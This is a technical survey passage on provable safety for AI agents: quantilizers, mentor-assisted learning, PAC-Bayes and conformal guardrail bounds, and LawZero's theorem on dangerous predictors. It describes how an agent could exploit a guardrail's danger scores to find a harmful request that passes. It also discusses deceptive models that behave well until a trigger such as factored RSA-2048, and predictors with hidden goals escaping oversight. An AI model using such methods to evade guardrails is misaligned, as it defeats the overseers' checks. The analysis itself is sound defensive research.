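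This approach requires trusting the base. If the company wants the quantilizer to do harm at most once in a million repairs with q = 0.01, the base must do harm at most once in 100 million. To show this with 95% confidence, the company needs a record of about 300 million harmless repairs, compared with 3 million to show a rate of one in a million. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where trusted distributions would come from and how anyone would estimate their expected error. It also warns that lowering q seems to improve performance while the risk grows, possibly until a sudden failure. A quantilizing agent also has no particular reason to build its successors as quantilizers.

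The bound also weakens quickly if the agent quantilizes each step of a longer task separately. Suppose a harm requires a particular combination of three steps, which occurs once in a million tasks under the base. With q = 0.01, each step can become 100 times as probable, so the combination can become a million times as probable. The bound on the probability of harm is then 1, which is vacuous. Quantilizing over whole plans keeps the factor at 100, but the designers then need a trusted distribution over plans.

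Usually the agent has only a model of the base, learned from examples, so the designers must divide the model's harm rate by q. Suppose the model behaves like the engineers 99.99% of the time and otherwise proposes something harmful that no engineer would do. Its expected log loss is only 0.0001 nats above that of a perfect model, so the designers would hardly notice the error. But if the score favours the harmful proposals, they make up 1% of the actions of a 0.01-quantilizer. The error raises the bound from one in 10,000 to about one in 100. To preserve the guarantee, the model would have to give no action a probability much above its true one, and a good average fit to the data does not ensure that.

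Carey's experiments with three simulated tasks had this weakness, because the quantilizers learned from recorded human play. The agents that simply maximized their score found ways to exploit it and performed badly by the true standard, and the quantilizers did better in all three tasks. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 was also clearly better than plain imitation in a hopping task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving a car up a hill and at pinball, the only task in which the theoretical guarantee applied.

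The company can avoid the model by asking the engineers for 100 independent proposals each time and letting the agent choose among them. The chosen repair can be harmful only if at least one of the 100 is, and the probability of that is at most one in 10,000. This gives the same bound as before but takes more of the engineers' time.

### Asking for help

An agent that can learn about actions only by trying them has no way to avoid irreversible mistakes, but a human *mentor* can show it what to do. The mentor's policy then serves as the comparator. The agent takes up less of the mentor's time if it asks for help only when it is unsure.

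In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) design a Bayesian agent of this kind. It collects its most probable world models until their combined posterior probability reaches β, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. If the worst case is as bad as possible for every policy, the agent hands the decision to the mentor. Otherwise, it does so with a probability that depends on how much better the mentor might do.

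Their main safety theorem covers any event that has never happened before, as long as a program can recognise it within certain limits on time and memory. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c·w),

the agent never causes the event for the first time, although the mentor might. Here w is the prior weight of the true world model. The constant c is the relative prior weight of a second model, which matches the true one until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No data from before the event can change the ratio of their weights, and the true model's weight very probably never falls far, by the same martingale argument that Bengio and colleagues use. If β is close enough to 1, the pessimistic model therefore stays in the agent's set. Causing the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor.

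The designers do not have to define harm or even recognise it, which is a large advantage over methods that learn from labels. But β must be extremely close to 1. If the true model takes 100 bits to describe and the event adds 20, then 1 − β has to be below about 8 × 10^−39 for 99% confidence. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first. If that raises the true model's weight to one half, 1 − β can be as high as 5 × 10^−9. They also prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that its requests for help die out, but they give no rates for either.

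Even with a mentor, the theorem assumes realizability, meaning that the agent's class of world models contains the true one. The results on performance also assume that the class of mentor models contains the mentor's policy. Cohen and Hutter regard the first assumption as innocuous if the class contains every computable probabilistic model, but no real machine can compute the posterior over that class.

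*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not use world models. On each of T rounds, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who then shows what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent never observes this probability. The product of these probabilities is the chance of getting through all T rounds without catastrophe, and regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's. The paper assumes *local generalization* throughout, meaning that if the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one, with an error of at most L times the distance between the two situations.

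Their first theorem shows that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the worst-case regret tends to 1, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. To prove this, they divide the possible situations into many sections and choose which action is right in each one independently, so asking about one section doesn't help with any other. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and 1,000 questions. The agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. In their construction, local generalization limits a wrong action's chance of causing catastrophe to 0.005%, but the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round is still only about 1 in 77,000.

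The positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs either to a known class of finite VC dimension, with situations that are not too concentrated, or to a class that meets a stricter condition. The algorithm runs exponential weights over the policies and occasionally asks the mentor at random, which limits how often it departs from the mentor's policy. It also asks whenever the mentor has not chosen the proposed action in any similar situation, which limits how dangerous each departure can be. As T grows, the regret and the share of rounds in which the algorithm asks both tend to zero.

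These rates depend heavily on n, the number of features that describe a situation. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, later improved the number of questions, with a slightly slower fall in regret. The table shows how both results scale for a million rounds, leaving aside constants, logarithms and other factors:

| Features | Questions, 2024 | Regret factor, 2024 | Questions, 2025 | Regret factor, 2025 |
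|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 32,000 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 250,000 | 0.06 | 100,000 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 0.52 | 530,000 | 0.53 |

With ten features, the mentor still makes more than half of the decisions and the regret has hardly fallen. Bringing the 2024 factor down to 0.01 would take 10^42 rounds. The theorems prove that an agent can become self-sufficient without a catastrophe, but in all but the simplest settings the mentor would be needed often for a very long time.

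The bound also depends on how safe the mentor is. If the mentor has a 99.9% chance of getting through all T rounds, the agent's chance is 99.9% minus the regret. The 2024 paper recommends that high-stakes applications have a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggests that it may be better to give up an application if no such mentor is available. The mentor only has to act safely, which is easier than judging the agent's plans. As Cohen and Hutter point out, a person may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster and still be very unlikely to carry it out.

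The 2025 paper still assumes realizability, but here the term means that the class contains the mentor's policy, not a true model of the world. Its main theorem extends the guarantee to agents whose actions change what happens next, and the paper notes that the usual regret bounds, which do without this assumption, are too weak for that theorem. A person's decisions are probably easier to model than the whole world, but people are not perfectly consistent, and designers who knew the mentor's rule exactly could program it instead of having the agent learn it.

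A small mismatch between the policy class and the mentor is enough to make the 2024 bound useless. Suppose situations have two features, L is 1, and the best policy in the class disagrees with the mentor on 0.1% of a million rounds. The agent may then depart from the mentor about a thousand times. Local generalization limits the added risk of each departure to about 0.4%, but a thousand departures can make catastrophe nearly certain.

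## What survives when an agent's actions change the data?

A guardrail changes the data as soon as the designers switch it on. The agent stops making the kinds of proposal that the guardrail blocks and tries others, and each action it allows alters the accounts and folders that later proposals concern. The new proposals gradually stop resembling those in the log, so a certificate calculated from the log no longer applies as it stands.

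### Stretching a certificate to new proposals

Suppose a certificate limits harmful passes to 0.1% of proposals, and deployment makes no proposal more than B times as likely as it was under the log's distribution. The harm rate is the sum, over all possible proposals, of each proposal's probability times its chance of passing and doing harm. If that chance stays the same for every proposal, each term grows by at most a factor of B, and so does the sum. With B = 100, the limit rises from 0.1% to 10%.

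Theorists of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from the results of their actions, call this ratio *concentrability*. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the largest ratio of the probability that a policy reaches some situation to the probability of that situation under a reference distribution. For policies learned from a fixed dataset, Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, suggests as a rule of thumb proceeding if the estimated ratio is below 30, taking extra care up to 100, and waiting for more data above 100. If a certificate limits harm to 0.1% of proposals, a ratio of 30 raises that limit to 3%.

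Designers can rarely check B, because it is a maximum over all proposals, including those missing from the log. If one kind of proposal had a probability of one in a million, a log of 10,000 proposals probably contains no example of it. If the agent now uses that kind for 1% of its proposals, B is at least 10,000, and the certificate doesn't rule out harm from every proposal of that kind. If the agent makes a kind of proposal that previously had zero probability, B is infinite. A quantilizer limits B by design, but only for a single choice.

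The designers could collect the agent's new proposals without labels and try to adapt the guardrail to them. Impossibility results for this problem, called domain adaptation, rule out a general solution. A learner without labels for the new proposals can fail even if no test that the filters can express distinguishes the old proposals from the new ones, and each description is as likely to be harmful as before. This is because the new descriptions may all differ from those in the log, in which case their labels could be anything. To exclude this, the designers have to assume that some filter in the class does well on both distributions, which is a mild form of realizability.

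In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose a separate check before each action that the world is still within the conditions for which the designers derived their guarantees. If it isn't, they treat all later guarantees as void. The open problems they list for agents built on language models include estimating bounds from dependent data and understanding how guarantees behave as conditions drift.

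### Searching for a proposal that passes

An agent also shifts the distribution merely by choosing among candidates. Suppose it draws k candidates independently from the log's distribution and submits the one it scores highest. The chance that at least one candidate is harmful and would pass the guardrail is at most k times the guardrail's risk. If that risk is exactly 0.1%, the limit for 100 candidates is 10% and the actual chance is 9.5%. For 1,000 candidates, the limit is 100% and the actual chance is 63%. If harmful shortcuts that the guardrail misses score highest, the agent submits one whenever it draws one, and the guardrail lets it through.

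This is the previous bound with B = k, since choosing the best of k independent draws makes no proposal more than k times as likely. The bound fails if the agent learns from the guardrail's responses. Suppose a harmful request has ten clauses with two possible wordings each, and the guardrail passes only one of the 1,024 combinations. An agent that tries combinations at random needs about a thousand attempts. If the guardrail also reports a danger score that falls with each clause that matches the passing combination, the agent can change one clause at a time, keep the changes that lower the score, and get through within 11 attempts. The formula for independent candidates gives about a 1% chance of success in that many attempts. Designers therefore have good reason to hide the scores and limit the number of attempts, though neither measure restores the original certificate.

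### PAC-Bayes bounds without independent records

The PAC-Bayes proof used independence in only one step, to control an average over possible logs. *PAC-Bayesian Inequalities for Martingales* (Seldin, Laviolette and colleagues, 2011) replaced that step with a condition that holds even if every record depends on earlier ones. A *martingale* is a running total whose next change has an expected value of zero, given everything that has happened so far. In each round, any filter has some probability of erring, given the past. The number of errors it has made so far, minus the sum of these probabilities, is a martingale however the agent behaves.

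Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds*, extended this approach to bounds that hold at all times at once. One of their bounds takes a simple form if every loss is 0 or 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every number of rounds t and every posterior ρ,

average of p ≤ 1.39 × (observed error rate) + 2(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/t.

Both the average of p and the observed error rate are averages over the t rounds and over filters drawn from ρ.

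To prove the bound, we give each filter a number that starts at 1. After each round, we multiply the number by e^(p/2), and also halve it if the filter erred. The expected factor is e^(p/2)(1 − p/2), which is never above 1, so the number is a supermartingale, like the inverse posterior weight in the Bayesian harm bound. The average of these numbers over the prior is also a supermartingale, and by Ville's inequality it stays below 1/δ forever with probability at least 1 − δ. The change-of-measure inequality then gives the bound for every posterior. The constant 1.39 is 2 ln 2, which comes from the halving.

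In the earlier example, with a KL divergence of 50 nats, 10,000 records and 95% confidence, the binary-KL bound for i.i.d. data gave 0.58% with no observed harm and 2.5% with an observed rate of 1%. The new bound gives 1.06% and 2.4% for the same two cases. The designers can lower the 1.06% to 0.59% by choosing a different constant in advance, but the bound is then looser when errors occur. Seldin and colleagues also have a binary-KL bound for dependent data, which gives 0.62% with no observed harm. It requires each filter to have the same p on every round, which won't hold if the agent gets better at deceiving the filter.

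So dropping independence loosens the bound only slightly. The designers can also recalculate the bound every day and stop whenever they like, which an ordinary confidence interval does not allow. If they care only about the system they actually ran, they can drop the prior too. They treat the whole system, including its rule for updating itself, as a single hypothesis, which makes the KL divergence zero. After 10,000 rounds without harm, the bound on the average of p is then 0.06%.

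The bound now concerns only the rounds that took place. If an agent was harmless for 10,000 rounds, with p at zero throughout, it satisfies the bound even if it is certain to do harm on the next round. Chugg and colleagues warn that such bounds may be meaningless if the data are too badly behaved. As with regret bounds, any conclusion about the next round needs a further assumption, such as that p never rises.

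Like regret bounds, it also scores every filter on the proposals that the agent made while facing the deployed filter. If the designers switch to a filter that would have made no errors on those proposals, the agent will start looking for the new filter's weaknesses instead.

### Steering the rate of harm

A system that gets feedback can correct itself as it goes, which lets it guarantee a long-run rate without assuming anything about the data. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can be calibrated in the long run on any sequence of outcomes, even if an adversary who knows the forecasting method picks the outcomes.

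The forecaster has to randomize, because an adversary who can predict the forecast can cause harm whenever it is below 50% and prevent harm otherwise. Harm would then follow every low forecast and no high one. Choosing randomly between, say, 49% and 51% prevents this, because the adversary has to pick the outcome without knowing which forecast will come up. If a guardrail passes only actions with a calibrated forecast of 1% or less, at most about 1% of the passed actions will do harm in the long run. But nobody observes what the blocked actions would have done, so nobody can check whether the high forecasts were too high.

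Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, leave out the forecasts and adjust the decisions directly. Take a guardrail that gives each action a danger score between 0 and 1 and passes it if the score is below a threshold θ. After round t, the threshold changes to

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η(ε − ℓₜ),

where ε is the target harm rate, η is a step size, and ℓₜ is 1 if a harmful action passed and 0 otherwise. With ε = 0.1% and η = 0.05, each harmful pass lowers the threshold by about 0.05, and each round without one raises it by 0.00005. The guardrail therefore needs 999 rounds without harm to recover from one harmful pass.

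Adding up the changes over t rounds and rearranging gives

harm rate = ε + (θ₁ − θₜ₊₁)/(ηt).

This equation is exact. It becomes a bound because the threshold can't fall far. At or below zero the guardrail blocks everything, so no harm passes and the threshold rises again. It therefore never drops below −η, and the harm rate is at most

ε + (θ₁/η + 1)/t.

If θ starts at 0.5, the error term is 11/t. Over 10,000 rounds, at most 21 harmful actions pass, 10 from the target rate and 11 from the error term.

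The derivation did not use a distribution, a hypothesis class or a useful danger score, although a guardrail with a useless score has to block more actions. The guardrail needs feedback only on the actions it lets through, because a blocked action has a loss of zero, whereas the exponential-weights algorithm needed the correct verdict on every proposal. However, a safe setting must exist. Lekeufack and colleagues allow for systems that take up to K rounds to become safe, such as a robot that can't change direction at once, and K then replaces the 1 in the error term. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors, Conformal Decision Policies* (2024) applies the same bound to agents that find out only after a delay whether their predictions about the others were right.

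The rule also keeps raising the threshold as long as no harm occurs. After a million harmless rounds, the threshold in the example reaches 50.5, although no danger score exceeds 1. Nearly a thousand harmful actions in a row could then pass before the guardrail blocked anything, and the overall harm rate would still be only 0.1%. Capping the threshold at 1 shortens this run to about 20 actions, and the bound still holds.

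Lekeufack and colleagues tested the method with a simulated robot that had to cross a busy area in a recorded video of pedestrians. The target was an average distance of at least two metres from the nearest person, and the controller adjusted how strongly the robot's planner avoided people. For comparison, another planner kept out of regions that were calibrated to contain the pedestrians' future positions. These are five of the runs:

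| Planner | Time to goal | Closest approach | Average distance | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | 0.2 m | 4.1 m | Yes |
| Avoids calibrated regions, fastest run | 24.7 s | 0.8 m | 4.8 m | Yes |
| Conformal controller, step size 50 | 20.0 s | 0.6 m | 3.3 m | Yes |
| Conformal controller, step size 1,000 | 16.2 s | 1.3 m | 3.6 m | No |
| Always very cautious | Never arrived | 2.3 m | 6.3 m | No |

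With a large enough step size, the controller was safe and faster than the planner that avoided calibrated regions. But all five runs, including the three with collisions, met the two-metre target on average, because long stretches with nobody nearby offset the moment of impact.

A guarantee on the long-run average does not protect against a harm that can happen only once. A single disaster in a million rounds adds one in a million to the average, which is well within any realistic target. The controller also learns by lowering its threshold after harm has occurred, which cannot help after a fatal event because there are no later rounds. Designers can get earlier feedback by counting near misses as losses, as the robot did with distance, but this helps only with disasters that usually follow near misses.

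### Learning policies without a true model

Instead of relying on a guardrail to handle the agent's behaviour, designers may want to learn the agent's policy itself, with a guarantee that doesn't assume a correct model of the world. PAC-Bayes bounds can provide one if each record is a whole episode, as in the robot experiments of Majumdar and colleagues. Steier explains that such a bound holds even if no policy in the class is optimal, because it uses the results of whole episodes rather than a model of how the world responds.

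Without a simulator, the designers have to judge new policies from episodes that an old policy produced. They weight each episode by how much more likely the new policy was to take the same actions. If the old policy chose at random between two actions at each of 20 steps, an episode can get a weight of about a million, and a few episodes then dominate the estimate. If the new policy is at most 1.1 times as likely as the old one to take each action, the weight is at most about 6.7. The bounds of Seldin and colleagues cover these weighted estimates even if the old policy kept changing in response to earlier results. Steier suggests centring the prior on the old policy, which favours posteriors with moderate weights. Long episodes remain a problem because the variance of the estimate grows with their length. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) surveys the simpler case of single-decision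 episodes, for which the bounds are more developed.

A certificate like this may show that every policy tried so far is bad, but finding a good one is a separate problem. In *agnostic policy learning*, the learner must find a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best in its class. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, study this problem because most guarantees in reinforcement learning assume that the learner can model the environment or the value of its actions exactly. They note that even mild misspecification can make these guarantees fail.

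The agnostic version is far harder for policies than for filters. Suppose a lock requires 20 yes-or-no choices in the right order and gives no signal until the end. There are about a million policies, one for each sequence, and a learner needs about half a million attempts on average to find the right one. For a million filters and a loose tolerance of 50 percentage points, the agnostic bound requires only about 150 labelled records. Filters need far less data because each labelled record can be used to score every filter, whereas an attempt at the lock tests only the one policy that makes those choices.

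In the worst case, then, the number of episodes grows in proportion to the number of policies or exponentially with the number of steps, whichever is smaller, unless there are few distinct situations. Jia and colleagues looked for classes that are easier to learn. Their measure, the *spanning capacity* C, is the largest number of situation–action pairs that the policies in a class can reach at any one step of a deterministic environment. For the lock it is about a million. For policies that always say no except in one particular situation, it is only 21 over 20 steps, however many situations there are. If the learner has a simulator that can start from any situation, the number of samples it needs lies between

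C ln(1/δ)/ε² and H·C ln(|Π|/δ)/ε²,

up to constant factors, where H is the number of steps and |Π| the number of policies. These bounds make no assumption about the environment.

Without a simulator, a small spanning capacity isn't enough. Jia and colleagues construct an environment with an enormous number of locks, and each episode presents one at random. The learner almost never sees the same lock twice, so it can't build on earlier attempts. For some policy classes, the number of episodes needed grows faster than any polynomial in C and H. Their algorithm POPLER avoids this if the policies also have what they call a sunflower structure, meaning that each policy can depart from a small core set only by passing through one of a few situations.

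Krishnamurthy and colleagues asked what kinds of access to the environment would help, such as being able to return to any situation already seen or to start from a reference distribution that covers all the situations that matter. Neither is enough alone. Even with a concentrability of 6, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps. In their construction, the reference distribution includes decoy situations that an agent could never reach in practice, and the rewards there cancel out the information in the real situations. A small B is therefore enough to carry over a certificate for a fixed filter, but not to learn a good policy.

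If the learner can both return to situations it has seen and start from a reference distribution, an algorithm exists that needs only a polynomial number of samples, provided that a stricter coverage condition holds and a small number of hidden states produces everything the agent observes. Putting an optimal policy in the class doesn't help if the learner can only return to situations it has seen. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) left open whether it helps when the learner has the reference distribution instead, and *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (2026) studies the same setting.

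The source of these samples matters for safety. In a simulator, half a million failed attempts use only computing time. In the real world, each attempt can do harm. Designers who avoid this by using only old data can penalize policies that rely on situations with few records. Steier points out that this pessimism protects against gaps in the data but not against a misspecified model, which can give wrong predictions with high confidence even where data are plentiful.

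### The two-door trap

Simulators and resets let a learner undo its mistakes. When mistakes can't be undone, no algorithm can guarantee low regret. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. One leads to permanent failure, with a loss of 1 on every later round, and the other leads to a loss of 0 forever. In world L the left door is fatal, and in world R the right door is. Before choosing, the agent observes the same things in both worlds.

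The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds until it has chosen. If it takes the left door with probability p, its expected loss over T rounds is pT in world L and (1 − p)T in world R. These add up to T, so the expected loss is at least T/2 in one of the worlds. Yet the simple policy "take the right door" has no loss in world L, and "take the left door" has none in world R. An agent that never chooses survives, but if each round of waiting adds a loss of 0.01, it loses 100 more than the best policy over 10,000 rounds, and its regret keeps growing in proportion to T.

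This doesn't contradict the regret bound for exponential weights, which compares the learner with other policies only on the rounds that the learner experienced. Behind the fatal door, every policy has a loss of 1 on every round, so the agent's regret in this sense is at most 1, even though a different first choice would have reduced its total loss by 10,000. When actions have lasting effects, low regret of this kind doesn't rule out disaster.

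Misspecification isn't the cause either. If a Bayesian agent has both worlds in its class with equal prior weight, realizability holds exactly, but the agent still has no reason to prefer one door. The cautious guardrail of Bengio and colleagues would block both doors, since each door is certain to cause harm under one of the two theories. Its harm bound holds, but the agent never opens a door.

The agent can escape this trap only with outside information, such as a mentor's answer or an inspection of the doors. Suppose each inspection correctly identifies the fatal door nine times out of ten, independently of the others. To bring the chance of a fatal choice below one in a million, the agent needs seven more inspections pointing to one door than to the other, because each extra one multiplies the odds of being right by nine. But the designers can measure this accuracy only on doors that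 someone has already opened.

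## Do current safe-by-design proposals still need a true model?

The 2024 harm bound holds only if one of the guardrail's theories is exactly true. Researchers have since tried two main ways to avoid this assumption, but neither fully removes the need for a true model. LawZero now proves safety relative to a Bayesian posterior that may be wrong. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel instead use hypotheses that describe only part of the world and can therefore be true without being complete.

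### A theorem about what training produces

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues study a system that answers questions with probabilities and can act as a guardrail for other systems. The ideal answers come from a posterior, Pₙ, which combines a very broad prior with a fixed dataset of n records. Nobody can compute Pₙ exactly, so training produces an approximation, the predictor Q. Their theorem addresses the risk that training accidentally produces a predictor that keeps calling harmful actions safe.

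The designers specify a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight. Before releasing an answer, the guardrail uses Q to estimate how much the release would raise the log-odds of H compared with withholding it. If H has probability p, its log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)). If the estimated increase reaches a limit α, the guardrail withholds the answer. A predictor is *dangerous* if deploying it behind this guardrail still raises the log-odds of H by more than a second limit, A_safe, over the whole deployment. The definition measures this increase under Pₙ, not under the real distribution, P*.

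The theorem says that at every step of training,

probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The probability is over the randomness of training, such as the initial weights. To define the two factors, Bengio and colleagues sort predictors into narrow bands by their training loss, which is zero only for Pₙ itself:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random.
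- C_bad limits how much training can raise that share. In every band and at every step, the share of dangerous predictors is at most C_bad times the share in the same band before training.

Write D for the set of dangerous predictors, ν₀ for the distribution of predictors before training and νₜ for the distribution after t steps. Then, adding up over the bands B,

νₜ(D) = Σ νₜ(D | B) νₜ(B)

≤ Σ C_bad ν₀(D | B) νₜ(B)

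≤ C_bad R_shell Σ νₜ(B) = C_bad R_shell.

The second line uses the definition of C_bad. The third uses the definition of R_shell and the fact that the probabilities of the bands sum to 1. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band before training, and training raises that share at most a thousandfold, the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

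The proof doesn't assume a true model, but it establishes very little. With a single band, the smallest valid C_bad times R_shell equals the highest probability of a dangerous predictor at any point in training, which is what the designers wanted to know. Bengio and colleagues call the theorem algebraic once the limit on enrichment is assumed. The safety case therefore depends on their arguments that both factors are small.

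### Why the factors might be small

The argument about R_shell applies to harms that require many coordinated errors. Suppose a chatbot could seriously damage the mental health of 100 users only if the guardrail misjudged 100 critical messages to each of them. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, only a fraction 10^−20,000 of the predictors would make all 10,000 errors. Bengio and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not assume independence in the theorem.

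The independence assumption is weak, though, because a neural network uses the same weights for every message. If 1% of predictors have learned that gradual flattery is harmless, that same 1% may make all 10,000 errors.

A geometric version of the argument has the same weakness. It treats a predictor's errors as a direction in a high-dimensional space where only a few dimensions matter for harm. If the space has a million dimensions, 10,000 of them matter and all directions are equally likely, the harmful dimensions contain 1% of the squared error on average. The probability that they contain at least 2% is at most e^−1,957. But if the errors effectively vary in only 1,000 dimensions, of which 10 matter, the same formula gives an upper bound of 14% on that probability. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the exponent can collapse if harmful errors lie along directions that the loss barely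 penalizes.

The argument that C_bad is small relies on *consequence invariance*. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains that the training signal contains no information about the effects of the system's predictions, so training cannot favour predictors that bring about a particular outcome. The predictor still learns to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, but it does so from a fixed dataset, and the designers do not choose between versions by what happens after deployment.

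The 2026 paper expresses this as a symmetry, which rules out some goals but not all. In its example, a marker moves left or right along a line, and the predictor's forecasts can influence each step. If the predictor treats the line and its mirror image alike, it can't steer the marker towards +5 from both sides, because any pull towards +5 must come with an equal pull towards −5. But it can still steer the marker towards 0, which stays in the same place in the mirror image.

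Training could also favour dangerous predictors by accident, if they shared some feature that helps reduce the loss. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing whether measurements such as gradients can identify stand-ins for dangerous predictors among predictors with the same loss. They also suggest searching for dangerous predictors within narrow loss bands. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it, since neither factor can be computed directly in practice. Another obstacle is that R_shell concerns random networks with loss as low as a trained network's, which are far too rare to find by drawing random weights.

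LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the result as a formal case resting on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee". The result covers hidden goals in the predictor, but not deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents that developers build on top of the predictor. It therefore doesn't cover a guardrail that allows one catastrophic action by honest mistake.

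### The posterior has to be safe too

Even a perfect approximation of Pₙ would be unsafe if Pₙ itself gave dangerous answers. Bengio and colleagues therefore also require that deploying Pₙ behind the guardrail raise the log-odds of H by at most A_safe. The limit on each answer doesn't guarantee this, because small increases can accumulate. If each of 1,000 answers raises the log-odds by 0.01 and the increases add up, the total is 10, which turns a one-in-a-million risk into a risk of about 2%. If Pₙ fails the condition, predictors close to it will probably be dangerous too. R_shell could then be close to 1, which would make the theorem uninformative.

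Under this condition, Bengio and colleagues also get a simpler result that does not involve C_bad. If Q converges to Pₙ as computing power grows, the deployed system becomes as safe as the posterior in the limit. The theorem is meant to cover the imperfect predictors that training produces before Q converges.

Both results use Pₙ to measure harm. Suppose the probability of H is one in 10,000 if the system withholds every answer. Suppose also that deployment doubles this probability according to Pₙ but actually raises it a hundredfold, to one in 100. With A_safe set to 1, the predictor is still not dangerous by the definition, because doubling the odds adds only 0.69 to the log-odds. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems do not settle whether Pₙ captures the relevant hazards.

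The theorem does not assume a true model, but the wider argument that the predictor is accurate about the world does. To connect Pₙ to the world, the paper requires realizability, which means that at least one causal model in the class must be correct, so that conditioning the prior on it gives exactly P*. The paper also requires that the data be informative about the true model and that the mechanisms behind future events were already at work in the past.

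### The same step in PAC-Bayes theory

Bengio and colleagues' theorem has a similar structure to PAC-Bayes bounds, though they do not make the comparison themselves. Both limit what a trained distribution can do by comparing it with a distribution fixed before training. PAC-Bayes theory does this with the change-of-measure inequality, in which the KL divergence between the two distributions acts as a penalty.

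We can apply that inequality to the event that a predictor is dangerous. Let π be the starting distribution and ρ the trained one, and let f be ln(1/π(D)) for dangerous predictors and 0 for all others. The average of e^f under π is then at most 2, so

ρ(D) ≤ (KL(ρ‖π) + ln 2) / ln(1/π(D)).

If one predictor in a billion is dangerous under π and the KL divergence is 10 nats, the limit on the dangerous share after training is 52%. With the same starting share and a C_bad of 1,000, the limit is one in a million. The KL divergence limits only an average of logarithms, so training can still put much of its weight on a few rare predictors. Similarly, a policy close to a trusted one in KL divergence can do far more harm than a quantilizer. If the starting share is 10^−20,000, a divergence of 50 nats gives a limit of 0.11%, but the bound becomes vacuous above about 46,000 nats. Ordinary adaptors for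 language models can need a divergence over ten times that large.

The assumption about C_bad therefore gives a much stronger conclusion than a KL divergence could, but nobody can check the assumption. In PAC-Bayes theory, the designers choose both distributions and can calculate the divergence between them. Their certificate also includes an error rate measured on labelled records, so it depends on observed outcomes. The LawZero theorem has no such term, because its estimate of harm comes from Pₙ.

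### Can a broad prior contain the truth?

The traditional way to defend realizability is to make the hypothesis class very large. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio proposes using computer programs of any length as hypotheses and giving shorter programs higher prior weight. The class would then include a correct hypothesis, "or at least the best hypothesis that a human could conceive".

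Known theories would get a relatively high prior weight, because a program can refer to them by their place in the scientific literature. In a catalogue of a million theories, such a reference takes 20 bits, which gives a prior weight of about one in a million. Bengio hopes that the AI could then overlook only theories that people have also overlooked. This would be useful, but the guarantee would again be relative, this time to the best human theory. If every human theory is wrong about a new kind of action, the AI may have no hypothesis that predicts the harm.

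The 2026 paper supports its realizability requirement in a similar way. Its causal models can use natural language, mathematics and code of unrestricted length, so they can express every known scientific model, but this doesn't show that one of the causal models is exactly right. The approach does partly avoid Demski and Garrabrant's objection that an agent can't contain a full model of a world that includes the agent. Pₙ is a mathematical ideal, so no machine has to store the true model. The objection applies instead to Q, which has to approximate Pₙ with limited memory and computing time.

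Their other objection was that a prediction can change what it predicts. Bengio and colleagues treat each released forecast as an action and look for one that remains correct after people react to it. There may be several such forecasts, or none. Suppose drivers avoid a road when the forecast probability of a traffic jam is above 50%, so that a jam occurs 20% of the time after such a forecast and 80% of the time otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 30 percentage points, even if the system models the drivers perfectly.

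Alignment researchers have also disagreed about how much realizability would help if it held. In a debate over a result by Michael Cohen on imitation learning, one side argued that having a correct model in the class helps little if training finds a deceptive one first. A deceptive model could pass every test by behaving well until it sees something that testers cannot fake, such as the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a factoring challenge.

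The other side replied that realizability, in its Bayesian form, lets us treat the real environment as a draw from the prior. If the designers also draw the training environments from that prior, a model can't tell deployment from training, and any signal that triggers harm in deployment is just as likely to appear in a test. After n harmless tests, each as long as the deployment, the probability of harm is on the order of 1/n. The sceptic agreed that realizability, defined this way, was the source of the difficulty, but doubted that it could hold in practice, because a competitive system learns from real text, which can reveal the date and whether anyone has factored the number.

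LawZero's theorem addresses the sceptic's original concern, that training may find a bad predictor even though a good one exists. It replaces the claim that training and deployment are similar with the claim that training doesn't favour dangerous predictors.

### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

Designers can allow hypotheses that describe the environment only partially, instead of enlarging the class until it contains a complete model. This is the idea behind *infra-Bayesianism*, which Kosoy described on AXRP as a framework for dealing with non-realizability in reinforcement learning. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* explains that the framework applies to agents that do not, or cannot, consider the true environment possible when they start learning.

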